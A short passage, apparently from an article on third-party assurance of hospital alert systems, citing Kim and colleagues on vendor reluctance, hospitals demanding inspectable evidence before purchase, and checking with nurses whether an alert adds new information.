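Companies may not volunteer for any tier. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not "fathom" any organisation the expert had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Hospitals can change this by refusing to buy an alert without a case they can inspect. Kim and colleagues also suggest that when money is short, assurance may be most valuable at the start, while dropping a bad idea still costs little. Before signing a contract, a hospital could spend an afternoon asking its nurses which patients they already worry about, to find out whether the alert would give them any new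 information.
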